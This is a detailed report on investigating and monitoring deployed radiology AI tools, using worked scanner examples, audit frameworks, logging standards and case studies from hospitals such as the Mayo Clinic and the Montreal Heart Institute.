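An alarm from an audit, a drift chart or the usage records seldom reveals its cause, which may lie in the AI, the scanners, the patients, the staff or the monitoring itself. In the example from the Royal College of Radiologists, the disagreement rate for pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% between two audits. The College suggests reviewing the affected cases and monitoring all pneumothorax detections more closely until the hospital understands the cause. It doesn't say which checks to do first, but it makes sense to start with those that take minutes and could make the others unnecessary. If the alarm suggests that the AI is missing serious disease, the hospital has to decide the same day whether to keep showing the AI's results, without waiting to find the cause.

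### Checks that need no images

Staff should first confirm that the data are complete. Suppose the earlier audit found 60 disagreements in 2,000 examinations, or 3%. If a faulty export then loses 1,250 examinations on which the AI and the report agreed, and nothing else changes, the same 60 disagreements make up 8% of the remaining 750. Comparing the number of eligible examinations in the PACS with the numbers of AI runs and final reports would reveal the missing examinations. If a language model reads the reports, staff should also check whether its supplier has updated it.

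Next, staff list everything that changed between the audits, including the AI version, its threshold, the scanner software, the series names and the routing rules. Since October 2024, British radiation rules have required an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year that version was installed. The year alone is too imprecise for tracing the cause of an alarm, so the hospital should record the full date.

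A busy hospital changes something most weeks, so an upgrade shortly before the alarm may be a coincidence. Plotting the disagreements by day can help identify the cause, because a software change should produce a jump on a known date, while a change in referrals is more likely to produce a gradual rise. Staff can also compare results with another hospital that uses the same AI, which they can find through the College's registry. If that hospital has different scanners but saw the same rise after the same AI update, the update is the more likely cause.

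### Two scanners behind one average

If these checks find nothing, staff split the disagreements by scanner, protocol, site and patient group. Suppose the later audit's 2,000 examinations, with 160 disagreements (8%), came from two scanners. Scanner A made 1,500 examinations and had 45 disagreements (3%), while scanner B made 500 and had 115 (23%).

The pooled figure of 8% is not accurate for either scanner. A manager who saw only that figure might raise the AI's threshold for both scanners to reduce false alarms, which would make the AI miss more disease on scanner A, where nothing was wrong.

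Staff also need to compare each scanner's current rate with its past rate. If scanner B's rate used to be 3%, something about the scanner has changed. If scanner B is new, its rate may have been 23% from the first day. This could happen with a new type of detector, like the one in the photon-counting CT that caused AI failures at the Mayo Clinic.

A split can also point to the wrong cause. Suppose 400 of scanner A's examinations and 400 of scanner B's came from the emergency department.

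| Disagreements | Emergency department | Other departments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 12 of 400 (3%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) | 45 of 1,500 (3%) |
| Scanner B | 92 of 400 (23%) | 23 of 100 (23%) | 115 of 500 (23%) |
| Both | 104 of 800 (13%) | 56 of 1,200 (4.7%) | 160 of 2,000 (8%) |

The upper rows show that, for a given scanner, the rate is the same in every department. Staff who looked only at the bottom row might blame the emergency department, because its overall rate is almost three times that of the others.

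Staff will find more false leads as they split the data in more ways. If the disagreement rate were really 8% everywhere, a group of 25 examinations would still have about a 5% chance of containing five or more disagreements, a rate of at least 20%. Staff who looked at 20 separate groups of that size would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one that looked nearly as bad as scanner B. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, therefore treat a subgroup result as a possible pattern that needs confirming in a large enough sample. The sample for scanner B can be small, because its next 100 examinations should contain about 23 disagreements if the problem is real and about three if it isn't.

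Radiologists should review the images only after that. They should look at the series the AI analysed, which may not be the one in the report, and compare the examinations where the AI and the report disagree with others from the same scanner where the AI was right. If most disagreements are flags that the report doesn't confirm, the likely causes are an artefact or a general rise in the AI's scores. If most are findings that the AI missed, it may be receiving the wrong series.

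### Mapping failures before they happen

An investigation goes faster if the hospital has already listed what could go wrong. One way to make this list is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering. Staff go through a process step by step and identify how each step could fail and what would follow. They score each failure for severity, likelihood, and how hard it is to detect before it does harm, then usually multiply the scores to get a risk priority number.

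On a scale of 1 to 4, a routing rule that silently skips one scanner might score 3 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which multiply to 12. A harmless artefact that causes obvious false alarms every day might score 1, 4 and 1, giving 4. But a rare, obvious failure that could kill someone would also score 4 (4 × 1 × 1). Liu and colleagues warn that the number only ranks risks for attention and doesn't measure safety, so a hospital shouldn't use a cutoff score to decide that a risk is acceptable.

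The medical algorithmic audit uses failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) as part of a wider process that goes beyond checking outputs against a reference standard. The auditors first define what the tool is for and what harm it could do. They then map the AI and the clinical pathway around it, using FMEA. Next, they gather the datasets and earlier evaluations, and get access to the model. After testing the tool, they decide how to reduce the risks and when to audit again.

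The testing includes reading through the errors to find common features, comparing subgroups, and changing the input to see how the output responds. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, side markers and shoulder position misled a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. For such tests, a hospital needs a way to submit chosen images and receive the results, but not the manufacturer's code. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should provide this access. Without it, a hospital could not rerun scanner B's examinations after changing the processing.

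The framework is an expert proposal with worked examples, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether hospitals that follow it find causes faster or harm fewer patients. They also acknowledge that FMEA can be incomplete and that different teams may reach different scores.

### Errors that no header field explains

Some failures affect patients who share a feature that the hospital's data don't record. In an audit of an AI for hip fractures, the overall error rate was 2.5%. The auditor read through the errors and noticed many hips with abnormal bones or joints, for instance from Paget's disease. Once all such hips were labelled, the error rate among them was found to be 50%. If they made up 2% of the X-rays, they would account for 40% of the errors. Splitting the results by age, sex or scanner might never have revealed this problem.

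A model for pneumothorax had a different hidden group, X-rays without a chest drain. Its AUC was 0.77 on these, 0.94 on X-rays with a drain and 0.87 overall. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a pneumothorax, so the model was partly recognising patients who had already been diagnosed. It was weakest on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Liu and colleagues count a correct answer reached this way as an error too, because it makes future errors likely.

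People found both groups through their knowledge of the task and a lot of labelling. Software can help by sorting images with similar embeddings into clusters. Suppose it sorts 2,000 examinations into 40 clusters of 50. At a disagreement rate of 3%, a typical cluster would contain one or two disagreements, so a cluster with ten would stand out. A radiologist would then look for what its images have in common, such as previous surgery or an unusual position, but there may be no shared feature that a person can recognise.

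Liu and colleagues say that clustering has helped in some audits but give no figures for how often. Clustering also amounts to testing many ways of splitting the examinations at once, so the hospital should use one set of examinations to find a group with a high error rate and another set to confirm that rate.

### Has disease become more common, or have the images changed?

The flag rate alone can't show why a tool is flagging more examinations. Suppose 10% of all examinations show disease, and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 13.5% of all examinations. If the flag rate then rises to 22%, prevalence may have doubled to 20%, or new image processing may have cut specificity to about 86% while prevalence stayed the same.

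*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for distinguishing a change in disease prevalence from other changes without diagnoses for the new examinations. The software compares the new examinations with a reference set, using both the AI's scores and image embeddings from a separate network. If either differs, it estimates the new prevalence from the scores. It then uses the known diagnoses in the reference set to resample that set to the same prevalence, and repeats the comparison to see whether a difference remains.

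| After matching the prevalence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The images no longer differ | Only the prevalence has changed |
| The images still differ, but an earlier difference in the scores has gone | Both have changed |
| The images still differ, and the scores either still differ or never did | Only the images have changed |

In tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, the method correctly identified a change in prevalence 85% of the time with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. For a change in equipment or image source, it was right 89% of the time with 500 images (250 examinations for mammography). When both had changed, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images, though the average for some combinations was 75%.

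Both comparisons are necessary. With 250 mammography examinations, comparing the scores alone detected a quarter of the equipment changes, while comparing embeddings detected at least 80% for most types of embedding. Some of the changes detected with embeddings may not have affected the AI's accuracy, as with other embedding alarms.

The cause matters because the wrong fix can do harm. If new image processing has caused the extra flags, but the hospital assumes disease has doubled and corrects the AI's probabilities to match, the correction will raise those probabilities further. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that such corrections can badly damage a model's calibration when the images have changed.

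The tests used the team's own models and created the shifts by resampling public datasets, so real upgrades to commercial tools may be harder to classify. A hospital would also need the AI's scores, which some products don't provide. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, since both change the images. Scanner B's 500 examinations would be about enough to run it, but staff would still need header fields and patient records to find out whether the scanner or the patients had changed.

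If the AI and the radiologists' reports disagree more often but neither the images nor the AI's scores have changed, a change in the reports is a plausible cause. Radiologists may have started to leave out small findings, or new staff may word them differently. The AI may still have become worse at detecting disease, because a failure confined to a few diseased patients hardly affects the comparison of images or scores.

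### What the hospital has to log

To find the cause of an alarm, a hospital needs to be able to reconstruct what the AI did. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record called MedLog, with nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The table shows how a radiology department could use it.

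| What to record | MedLog field | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI version and operating threshold | Model | Dating a change in the AI or its settings |
| Identifier of the series analysed | Inputs | Finding the exact images and rerunning them |
| Scanner, its software and the protocol | Inputs, by way of the DICOM header | Splitting the errors by equipment |
| Score, flag and time of the result | Outputs and header | Trying another threshold on past cases |
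| Whether the radiologist opened, accepted or rejected the result | Outcomes and feedback | Finding out whether an error reached the patient |
| Final diagnosis, when known | Outcomes | Deciding whether the AI was wrong |

The threshold needs its own entry because a hospital or supplier can change it without changing the version. For large inputs such as images, MedLog stores an identifier instead of a copy, so the identifier has to keep working after the PACS archives the examination.

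MedLog creates a record when a run starts and adds the results later, so a run that fails for technical reasons is still recorded. It has no record of examinations that never reached the AI.

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places, none of them in radiology. In an intensive care unit in Bern, it recorded warnings from a model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. The records showed that the predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory test became older, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Bedside staff could not have seen this pattern, because it appeared only across many records.

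### Choosing a response

Once the hospital knows the cause, or has to act without knowing it, it has several options.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk | Test before normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The AI still ranks patients well but its scores have shifted | Fewer false alarms but more missed disease, or the reverse | Sensitivity and flag rate on local cases not used to choose the threshold |
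| Narrower routing rule | The fault affects a group that staff or headers can identify | Excluded patients lose the AI's help without staff realising | A replay of recent headers, to see which examinations the rule sends and skips |
| Retraining by the supplier | The AI has become worse at telling disease from its absence | New errors in patients or on scanners that had no problem | Both versions on the same local cases, then shadow mode |
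| Return to an earlier version | The trouble began with an AI update | Old faults return, or the old version doesn't suit newer scanners | The old version on recent examinations, including cases the update was meant to fix |
| Suspension | Serious harm is possible and no quicker remedy is safe | Loss of correct alerts that staff rely on | A period in shadow mode that meets limits set in advance |
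| Incident report | An error harmed a patient, nearly did so, or affected diagnosis or treatment | Staff wait for a reply and leave the fault in place | The test for whichever repair the hospital makes |

For scanner B, a separate threshold may be enough, as it largely was after the mammography upgrade in Aberdeen. Suppose the next 200 examinations contain six disagreements. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%, so the disagreement rate has clearly fallen from 23%. But when disease is rare, the rate can be low even if the AI misses cases, so the hospital also has to run the AI on confirmed cases from scanner B. As in the audit example, it needs 69 to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

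A narrower routing rule works only if the hospital can recognise the group before the AI runs. The hospital can exclude scanner B using a single header field, but no standard field records that a hip is deformed, so a radiographer would have to mark those X-rays. Liu and colleagues warn that exclusions can create a two-tier service if the excluded patients get worse care.

Retraining is up to the supplier, and regulation affects how long it takes. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes three ways to handle a planned change under the EU's medical device rules. The change may fall within an approved change-control framework, count as a substantial modification that requires a new conformity assessment, or need only an update to the technical documentation. A hospital waiting for a retrained model should ask the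 supplier which applies.

Suspending the AI also has a drawback. In the earlier pneumothorax example, turning it off would lose 16 correct diagnoses in every 10,000 X-rays, though it would also prevent 40 false ones. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum performance below which the hospital immediately withdraws the tool. This avoids an argument during a crisis, but the limit has to allow for chance. If a hospital checks sensitivity every month on 20 diseased patients and stops the tool whenever it falls below 80%, a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% has about a 40% chance of being stopped within a year.

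The Royal College of Radiologists tells British hospitals to report adverse incidents through their own incident system and the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the vendor is involved. Liu and colleagues would include errors that a local safeguard caught in time, because other hospitals may not have that safeguard. Gradual decline is harder to report because drift doesn't count as an adverse event, according to a review cited in *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) of 943 adverse events in the FDA's database involving 823 AI devices. Scanner B's false alarms might therefore never appear in that database unless one affected a patient.

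### Deciding whether to accept a new version

AEGIS, the framework in that paper, comes from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden. It governs model updates and doesn't search for the cause of a local failure. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, npj Digital Medicine published the work on 13 October 2026, but the figures here come from the March preprint.

AEGIS tests each new version on a fixed set of cases that the developers never use for training, and on recent cases that may reveal drift. It then gives one of four decisions:

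- Approve: the new version is no worse than the previous one on the fixed set, stays within a set margin of a reference result, and passes the checks for drift and fairness.
- Conditional approval: there is minor drift or a concern about fairness, so the new version needs closer monitoring.
- Clinical review: performance is only just above the safety limit or has fallen too far below the reference, so people have to decide.
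- Reject: any safety measure is below its limit.

A separate alarm covers the version already in use. It goes off if that version performs too poorly on recent cases or if there is major drift. If an update is rejected and this alarm also goes off, neither version is good enough to run, and the hospital has to restrict or suspend the tool.

Afdideh and colleagues tried the framework on brain-tumour scans and on the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 11 rounds of sepsis updates, it approved eight versions, approved one conditionally, sent one for clinical review and rejected one whose sensitivity was 0.428, below the minimum of 0.65. The alarm went off twice, once with the rejection and once with an approval.

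Afdideh and colleagues attribute the alarm that came with an approval to major drift, but their example rules allow approval only if drift is minor at most. They may have used different rules or separate drift scores in the sepsis test. They describe all their thresholds as illustrative, so a supplier would have to justify its own.

A supplier's approval also depends on the cases in its fixed set. If none came from a scanner like B, the new version could pass every check and still fail on that scanner. The hospital should test the new version on its own confirmed cases from scanner B before installing it.

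## What have working monitoring programmes found?

Hospitals have published few real investigations to compare with the invented example of Scanner B. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. It describes how the radiology department at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, monitors 17 AI tools that it developed itself. Programmes elsewhere also cover commercial tools, and one spans seven countries.

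### Seventeen tools at the Mayo Clinic

The clinic set up its AI team in 2019 but began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024. Together, its tools run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs, measure them or improve images, so they give radiologists extra information rather than flag urgent disease.

A tool that measures body composition runs about 8,160 times a week, or 78% of all runs, while three others run only three or four times each. If a tool with 29 runs a week stopped completely, the clinic's total would fall by just 0.3%. Cook and colleagues chart each tool separately to avoid missing such a failure.

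| How often | What the clinic checks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Technical failures, high memory use, errors that staff notice | Automatic emails to IT staff, and help-desk tickets |
| Weekly | Runs per tool, failures, radiologists' responses, scanner settings, patient demographics | Dashboards, control charts and statistical tests for drift |
| Annually | The year's failures and their causes, users' opinions, whether the tool still meets a need | A review of each tool, which a steering committee requires |

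The control limits for run counts come from earlier calendar years. The limits for scanner settings and patient demographics come from the data used to develop the tool, so they can reveal both a mismatch present from the first day and later drift. Software also sends an alert when a header contains a new value, such as an unfamiliar scanner model.

Measuring whether anyone uses a tool turned out to be hard. Run counts overstate use because a tool can run automatically on scans where nobody looks at the result. Clicks in the clinic's own image viewer understate it because radiologists can read a result without clicking. Orders can overstate or understate use, since a doctor may order an analysis without anyone choosing the scan protocol that triggers it, or the protocol may trigger an analysis that nobody ordered. Radiology reports also miss some uses because radiologists rarely mention that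 an image they read was denoised.

For four tools, radiologists formally accept results, reject them or send them back for correction. Specialists in image processing correct the outlines from another four. Staff review the output of the other nine, but the clinic doesn't record a formal response, so for more than half of its tools it relies on staff to submit a ticket when a result is wrong.

### Two tools that stopped running

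One of the clinic's tools does tractography, which maps the brain's nerve fibres from an MRI scan. It normally runs 29 times a week, but a weekly email of run counts and the tool's control chart showed the team that its count had fallen to zero. The team found that no series with the expected description was reaching the tool, and learned from the MRI technologists that the description had changed. IT support staff ran the tool by hand on request until the team had updated the routing rule.

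The scans and the model were both fine. Cook and colleagues say that before 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing, and the wait delayed their reports. The new checks probably shorten these gaps, but the article gives no figures for how long they lasted before and after the checks began.

A week with no runs is weaker evidence of a failure when a tool is seldom used. If a tool averages three runs a week and its scans arrive independently, it will have no runs in about one week out of 20, which would cause two or three false alarms a year. At an average of 29 runs a week, an empty week would practically never happen by chance. For the least-used tools, a hospital would do better to count eligible scans that have no AI result.

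The runs of a tool that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning also fell to zero. This time the series descriptions were unchanged and the scanners were still producing suitable images. A recent change to the clinic's technical systems had made it impossible to route them to the tool. The specialist who had originally asked for the tool pointed out that another model, already in use elsewhere in the clinic, could do the job. The team retired the old one instead of repairing it, which freed computing capacity and removed a source of confusion. (The article still lists it among the 17.)

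An unexpected rise in clicks can also be informative, because it may reflect mistakes rather than more clinical use. In one week, clicks on the body-composition results rose far above their usual level, mostly because one new user who wanted the results of a kidney-stone tool had clicked on the body-composition results listed beside them. The mistake mattered because accepting a result allows it into the patient's record. The team explained the mistake to the user and improved the training materials.

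### Vessel images that were too large

One case took much longer to solve. A tool that outlines the arteries of the neck and the base of the brain repeatedly failed to produce any output. Image specialists normally correct the tool's outline before making a 3D picture for the doctors. When the tool failed, they had to draw the whole outline themselves, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 minutes to 44.

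The tool runs about 159 times a week, so each rise of 5 percentage points in its failure rate would add roughly three hours a week to the specialists' work. But the 25-minute difference may overstate the tool's benefit, because the failures were concentrated in unusually large scans, which may take longer to outline by hand anyway.

The specialists submitted tickets, but each case looked different and nobody could see a pattern. A running average also made the problem look small, because it stayed below 5% while the monthly failure rate climbed through much of 2024. The team found the cause only at the annual review, when they compared all the failures with all the successes.

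The failures came from series with a large image matrix (the number of pixels across and down each slice) or very thin slices. Both are common on the new photon-counting CT scanners, which at first seemed to be responsible because they had a far higher failure rate than the older scanners. But the tool processed many of their images without trouble. A series with 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and 0.4 mm slices contains eight times as much data as one of the same body part with 512 × 512 pixels and 0.8 mm slices. The tool often worked on these larger series for over an hour before it stopped, longer than a specialist would have needed to do the job by hand.

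The team changed the routing rule to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. Patients therefore kept access to the tool for photon-counting scans on which it worked well, which they would have lost if the team had relied only on the comparison between scanners and excluded all photon-counting scans. The team also began developing a new model for both types of scanner.

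The routing rule ended the long waits, but the excluded patients still did not get an AI outline. The rule also lowers the measured failure rate, partly by removing difficult scans from the count. The hospital should therefore keep counting the excluded scans until the new model is ready, because the problem would otherwise look solved on the dashboard.

This case suggests that the clinic was checking in the right place but reviewing the results too rarely. Daily alerts and tickets recorded individual failures, and by the yearly review the clinic had enough of them to find the cause. Comparing failure rates by scanner and image size every month would probably have revealed it sooner.

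### What clinicians' ratings showed in Montreal

PACS-AI is an open-source platform that hospitals run on their own computers. It retrieves examinations from the PACS, sends each one to the AI models whose rules it matches, and shows the results in a viewer. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026), which the platform's developers co-wrote, reports that six sites have installed it, including an engineering school, Polytechnique Montréal. Four of the sites mainly use it to analyse old images, and the usage figures come from only one, the Montreal Heart Institute.

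Three models there analyse coronary angiograms, X-ray videos of the heart's arteries, to estimate how well each side of the heart pumps and how narrow the arteries are. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform created 607 jobs from 413 angiogram studies and completed 515 of them. The other 92 (15.2%) all failed because the retrieved study contained no diagnostic coronary angiography, and the platform rejected them before any model ran.

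If the patients never had a diagnostic angiogram, the platform was right to reject the jobs, and they shouldn't count as failures. If the images existed but the platform hadn't retrieved them, patients missed out on a result. Kadoury and colleagues describe the cause as "absent diagnostic views", which suggests the first explanation, but a hospital would have to check its PACS to be sure. The platform makes this easier by recording a reason whenever a model doesn't run, so staff can tell a rejected study from a crash.

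Clinicians can also rate any result, and a negative rating opens a short questionnaire about the reason. In the 13 weeks to 3 August 2026, they gave 638 ratings, of which 498 (78.1%) were positive.

| Reason for a negative rating | Number |
|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement with a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong series or wrong side of the body | 19 |
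| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

A count of completed jobs can't reveal errors like the 41 missed findings. But these findings don't give an error rate, because clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports and, as Kadoury and colleagues acknowledge, review flagged and discordant cases more often than others. If clinicians had rated all of the roughly 4,280 reports implied by these figures, the approval rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 97%. Some of the ratings were also of models running in shadow mode.

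Separate studies measured the accuracy of two of the models in live use. DeepRV, which looks for poor pumping on the right side of the heart, had an AUC of 0.83 in 82 patients with a severe type of heart attack. However, a supplementary table gives an AUC of 0.65 for this type of heart attack overall, which is hard to reconcile with 0.83, and 0.55 when the blockage was in the right coronary artery. An AUC of 0.55 is barely better than chance, and a blocked right coronary artery is the usual reason a heart attack damages the right side of the heart, so the model is weakest where doctors would most want its answer. Tracking completed jobs or response times would not have revealed this problem.

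The platform's checks before release caught further faults. Some models for heart ultrasound lacked files they needed, including the component that recognises which view an image shows. The label for another model named the wrong type of imaging. The team also found that a model could give different results with different versions of PyTorch, the software library it runs on, because the versions process images differently. The team now supplies ten test examinations with each model, and a hospital has to reproduce the original predictions before using the model. This tests the installation well, but ten stored examinations can't show whether the model suits the hospital's own patients.

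### Commercial tools in screening and community practice

Mayo and Montreal developed their own models and can inspect or change them. Most hospitals buy their tools, and there is less published evidence on monitoring bought tools.

In January 2023, Moscow's compulsory health insurance system began paying for mammograms to be interpreted by Celsus, a commercial AI product. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes how testers had already checked Celsus repeatedly, including a fifth calibration test just before the paid service began. In the first functional test, it didn't meet the requirements for labelling and displaying its results. Later, 33 users gave feedback on individual results, and 79.2% of their 8,406 responses agreed with the AI.

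The article credits continuous testing and monitoring with making the product more accurate and stable. Feedback from 33 users and a series of tests could well have helped the developer, but companies improve their products between versions anyway, and the programme had no comparison group. Like the Montreal ratings, the agreement rate shows what users thought of the results, not how many were correct.

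*Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring of FDA-approved artificial intelligence* describes a system that compares a commercial pulmonary embolism tool's results with radiologists' reports, which a language model reads. In 111 cases, the tool flagged an embolism but the language model found none in the report. The system sent alerts for 29 of these cases because the radiologist had not engaged with the AI result, and four turned out to have real emboli.

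About one alert in seven revealed a clot that would otherwise have gone unreported. The AI had detected these clots and the radiologists had missed them, so the monitoring was unusual in helping individual patients while it collected data about the tool. The study's summary appears on the website of Aidoc, which sells AI for this purpose, so independent confirmation would be useful.

The same study reports that a 2–3% decline in the tool's specificity doubles or triples the number of discrepancies, and that the change is detectable within about three weeks. Such an increase is plausible if the tool rarely raised false alarms before the decline. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot and specificity falls from 98% to 96%. False alarms double, from 18 to 36. But if sensitivity falls by the same two points, from 90% to 88%, missed clots rise only from 10 to 12. Detecting a fall in sensitivity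 may therefore take far longer than three weeks.

Maehara, Guyant and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring AI Performance After Deployment*, use an open language model to compare a pulmonary embolism tool's results with CT reports. A New York network of 19 hospitals and 20 imaging centres set up a quality oversight process for Aidoc's embolism tool. Carey reports in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* that the researchers concluded experts should continue to review the AI's results.

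Some practices find failures by testing tools locally before installing them. Greensboro Radiology in North Carolina turned down several FDA-cleared tools because they performed worse than expected on its own patients, as the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) reported from a webinar in April 2024. Accounts of monitoring rarely include such cases, because a tool that fails its local test never goes into clinical use there. If more practices test tools this way, the tools that remain in use will look more reliable than the market as a whole.

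In the same webinar, Dasa, a Brazilian diagnostics company, described how it checks an in-house tool that removes noise from MRI scans. Nobody has a perfect noise-free image for comparison, so Dasa measures how similar the output is to the input. If they are almost identical, the tool has probably removed too little noise, and if they differ too much, it may have removed anatomy as well. The check doesn't need a diagnosis, but an average similarity score could miss the loss of one small lesion.

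### Frameworks for many tools and many hospitals

A hospital with dozens of AI tools also needs to decide in advance who responds to which signal. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe how Stanford Health Care does this in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*. Its framework covers AI throughout the organisation, including generative AI, and has three parts:

- System integrity: whether the tool is running, whether it produces errors, and whether changes to other IT systems have affected it.
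- Performance: whether it stays accurate as medical practice and the incoming data change.
- Impact: whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

Each tool has a plan that specifies the measures, when staff review them, who must respond to a change and how. For Mayo's tractography tool, such a plan might require a named IT staff member to check the series descriptions with the MRI technologists if the tool has not run for a week. The prostate tool shows why impact needs a separate check. Repairing the route to it would have restored system integrity, but the clinic no longer needed the tool.

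Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, described the same three parts at a webinar in January 2026. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), he also said organisations need to identify unsuccessful uses of AI quickly and end them.

Unilabs, a European diagnostics company, monitors 15 AI tools across seven countries, with more than a thousand users. Its clinical lead for AI, Geraldine Dean, explained the approach at a webinar in March 2026, summarised in *How to monitor AI in radiology* by deepc, which sells a platform for running imaging AI. Dean divides the work into process, product and people, following the Royal College of Radiologists. Process covers whether results arrive consistently, what share of examinations get a result, and how long results take. In a draft of its guidance, the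 College defined product as whether the algorithm still detects findings accurately, and people as whether staff use it appropriately, without relying on it too much or ignoring it.

The two schemes mostly overlap, but only Stanford's has a separate assessment of whether a tool is worth keeping, and only Unilabs' has a separate category for staff behaviour. Unilabs would put the case of the Mayo user who clicked on the wrong results under "people". At Stanford, it is less clear who would be responsible for it.

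A hospital cannot learn from either scheme whether its results are normal for the tool. The ACR's Assess-AI registry is meant to show this by comparing the performance of a department's AI tools with that of similar tools at other institutions. Departments send their data through ACR Connect, which is free to ACR members. Christoph Wald, who chaired the ACR's informatics commission, said at the end of 2024 in Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms* that the registry would save each practice from having to invent its own monitoring. Awais and Rehman group it with ACR programmes for testing models locally and for certifying a department's overall management of AI.

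A registry can reveal a mismatch that has existed since the first day, which a hospital's own control charts miss. But a hospital can also compare badly when nothing is wrong, because lower prevalence alone reduces the positive predictive value. Wald also said that a model is likely to work well where the patients and the prevalence resemble those in its training data. Hospitals therefore need a comparison group with similar patients, or separate figures for sensitivity and specificity.

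Pooling doesn't make a hospital's own figure more precise, either. A registry might measure a tool's average sensitivity to within one percentage point, but a hospital that has found 80% sensitivity in 69 patients with the disease still has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points.

### Who noticed first?

The programmes differ so much in scale and in what they measure that their results don't form a league table.

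| Programme | Tools and scale | Signals watched |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 17 in-house tools, over 10,000 runs a week | Run counts, failures, clicks, scanner settings, patient demographics, user feedback |
| PACS-AI in Montreal | Three in-house angiography models, 413 studies in about seven weeks | Completed jobs, reasons for failure, clinicians' ratings |
| Moscow mammography | One commercial tool, 8,406 responses from 33 users | Repeated calibration tests, radiologists' agreement |
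| Embolism monitoring by language model | One commercial tool | Differences between AI and report, whether the radiologist engaged with the result |
| Stanford Health Care | Traditional and generative AI across the organisation | System integrity, performance, impact |
| Unilabs | 15 tools, seven countries, over 1,000 users | Process, product, people |
| Assess-AI | Tools at many institutions | Performance data, compared between sites |

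The individual problems are more revealing, particularly when sorted by who or what noticed them first.

| Problem | First sign | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed MRI series at Mayo | Weekly run count | No AI results |
| System change at Mayo that cut off the prostate tool | Weekly run count | No AI results |
| User at Mayo clicking on the wrong results | Weekly count of clicks | Unneeded results could enter patient records |
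| Oversized vessel images at Mayo | Often tickets from image specialists, with the cause found at the annual review | No AI outline, and slower work |
| PET tool at Mayo that handled too few radioactive tracers | Users' comments at the annual review | Some scans without the tool's help |
| Studies without suitable images in Montreal | Platform log | No AI results for 92 jobs |
| Missed findings in Montreal | Clinicians' ratings | 41 possible errors |
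| Emboli missing from radiologists' reports | Automatic comparison of AI and report | Four extra clots found |

Automatic checks mostly caught problems that change a count. People usually noticed when the output itself was wrong or not useful enough. Cook and colleagues agree that finding algorithmic failures needs a person in the loop. The embolism system is a partial exception because it found disagreements automatically, but someone still had to decide which ones involved real clots.

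Most of the problems interrupted a service, and none was a measured fall in diagnostic accuracy after a tool went live. Mayo could check three of its tools for such a fall, because it keeps the AI outlines that specialists have corrected. It can compare each corrected outline with the AI's original using the Dice coefficient, which is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. *State of the AI* explains this method but gives no results from it.

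Published series of accuracy measurements are rare. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, cites one for a COVID-19 diagnostic AI. The AI was not very accurate, but its AUC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74 across the four quarters of that period. Chance could explain that variation. If each quarter had included 100 infected and 100 uninfected patients, the AUC would commonly have moved by about 0.04 with no change in the AI.

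The London breast-screening test is the closest example of monitoring that caught an accuracy problem, but it was a research project in shadow mode, and the team acted on recall rates rather than diagnoses. Retrospective studies found the Aberdeen and Swiss problems. The FAMOS simulation by Luis and colleagues had no reference standard.

Installed tools may lose accuracy more often than these findings suggest. A run count of zero is obvious within a week, but detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes months of confirmed diagnoses, which few hospitals collect routinely. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) says that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust performance monitoring, and ten of the 16 radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues were not yet monitoring theirs. Hospitals may also be less willing to publish missed diagnoses than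 problems caused by a renamed series.

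## Who is responsible for local monitoring, and can hospitals afford it?

Manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor their devices after sale. As of late 2026, far fewer laws require hospitals to check whether an AI tool works on their own patients. Most guidance for hospitals is professional advice, which they follow as far as staff and money allow.

| | Binding on hospitals | Binding on manufacturers | Advice |
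|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | An inventory of software that helps interpret X-ray, CT and other ionising-radiation images | A surveillance system and plan, and deadlines for reporting serious incidents | The Royal College of Radiologists' four steps |
| European Union | Duties under the AI Act, for medical devices from August 2028 | Surveillance under the medical device rules | A joint statement by five radiology societies |
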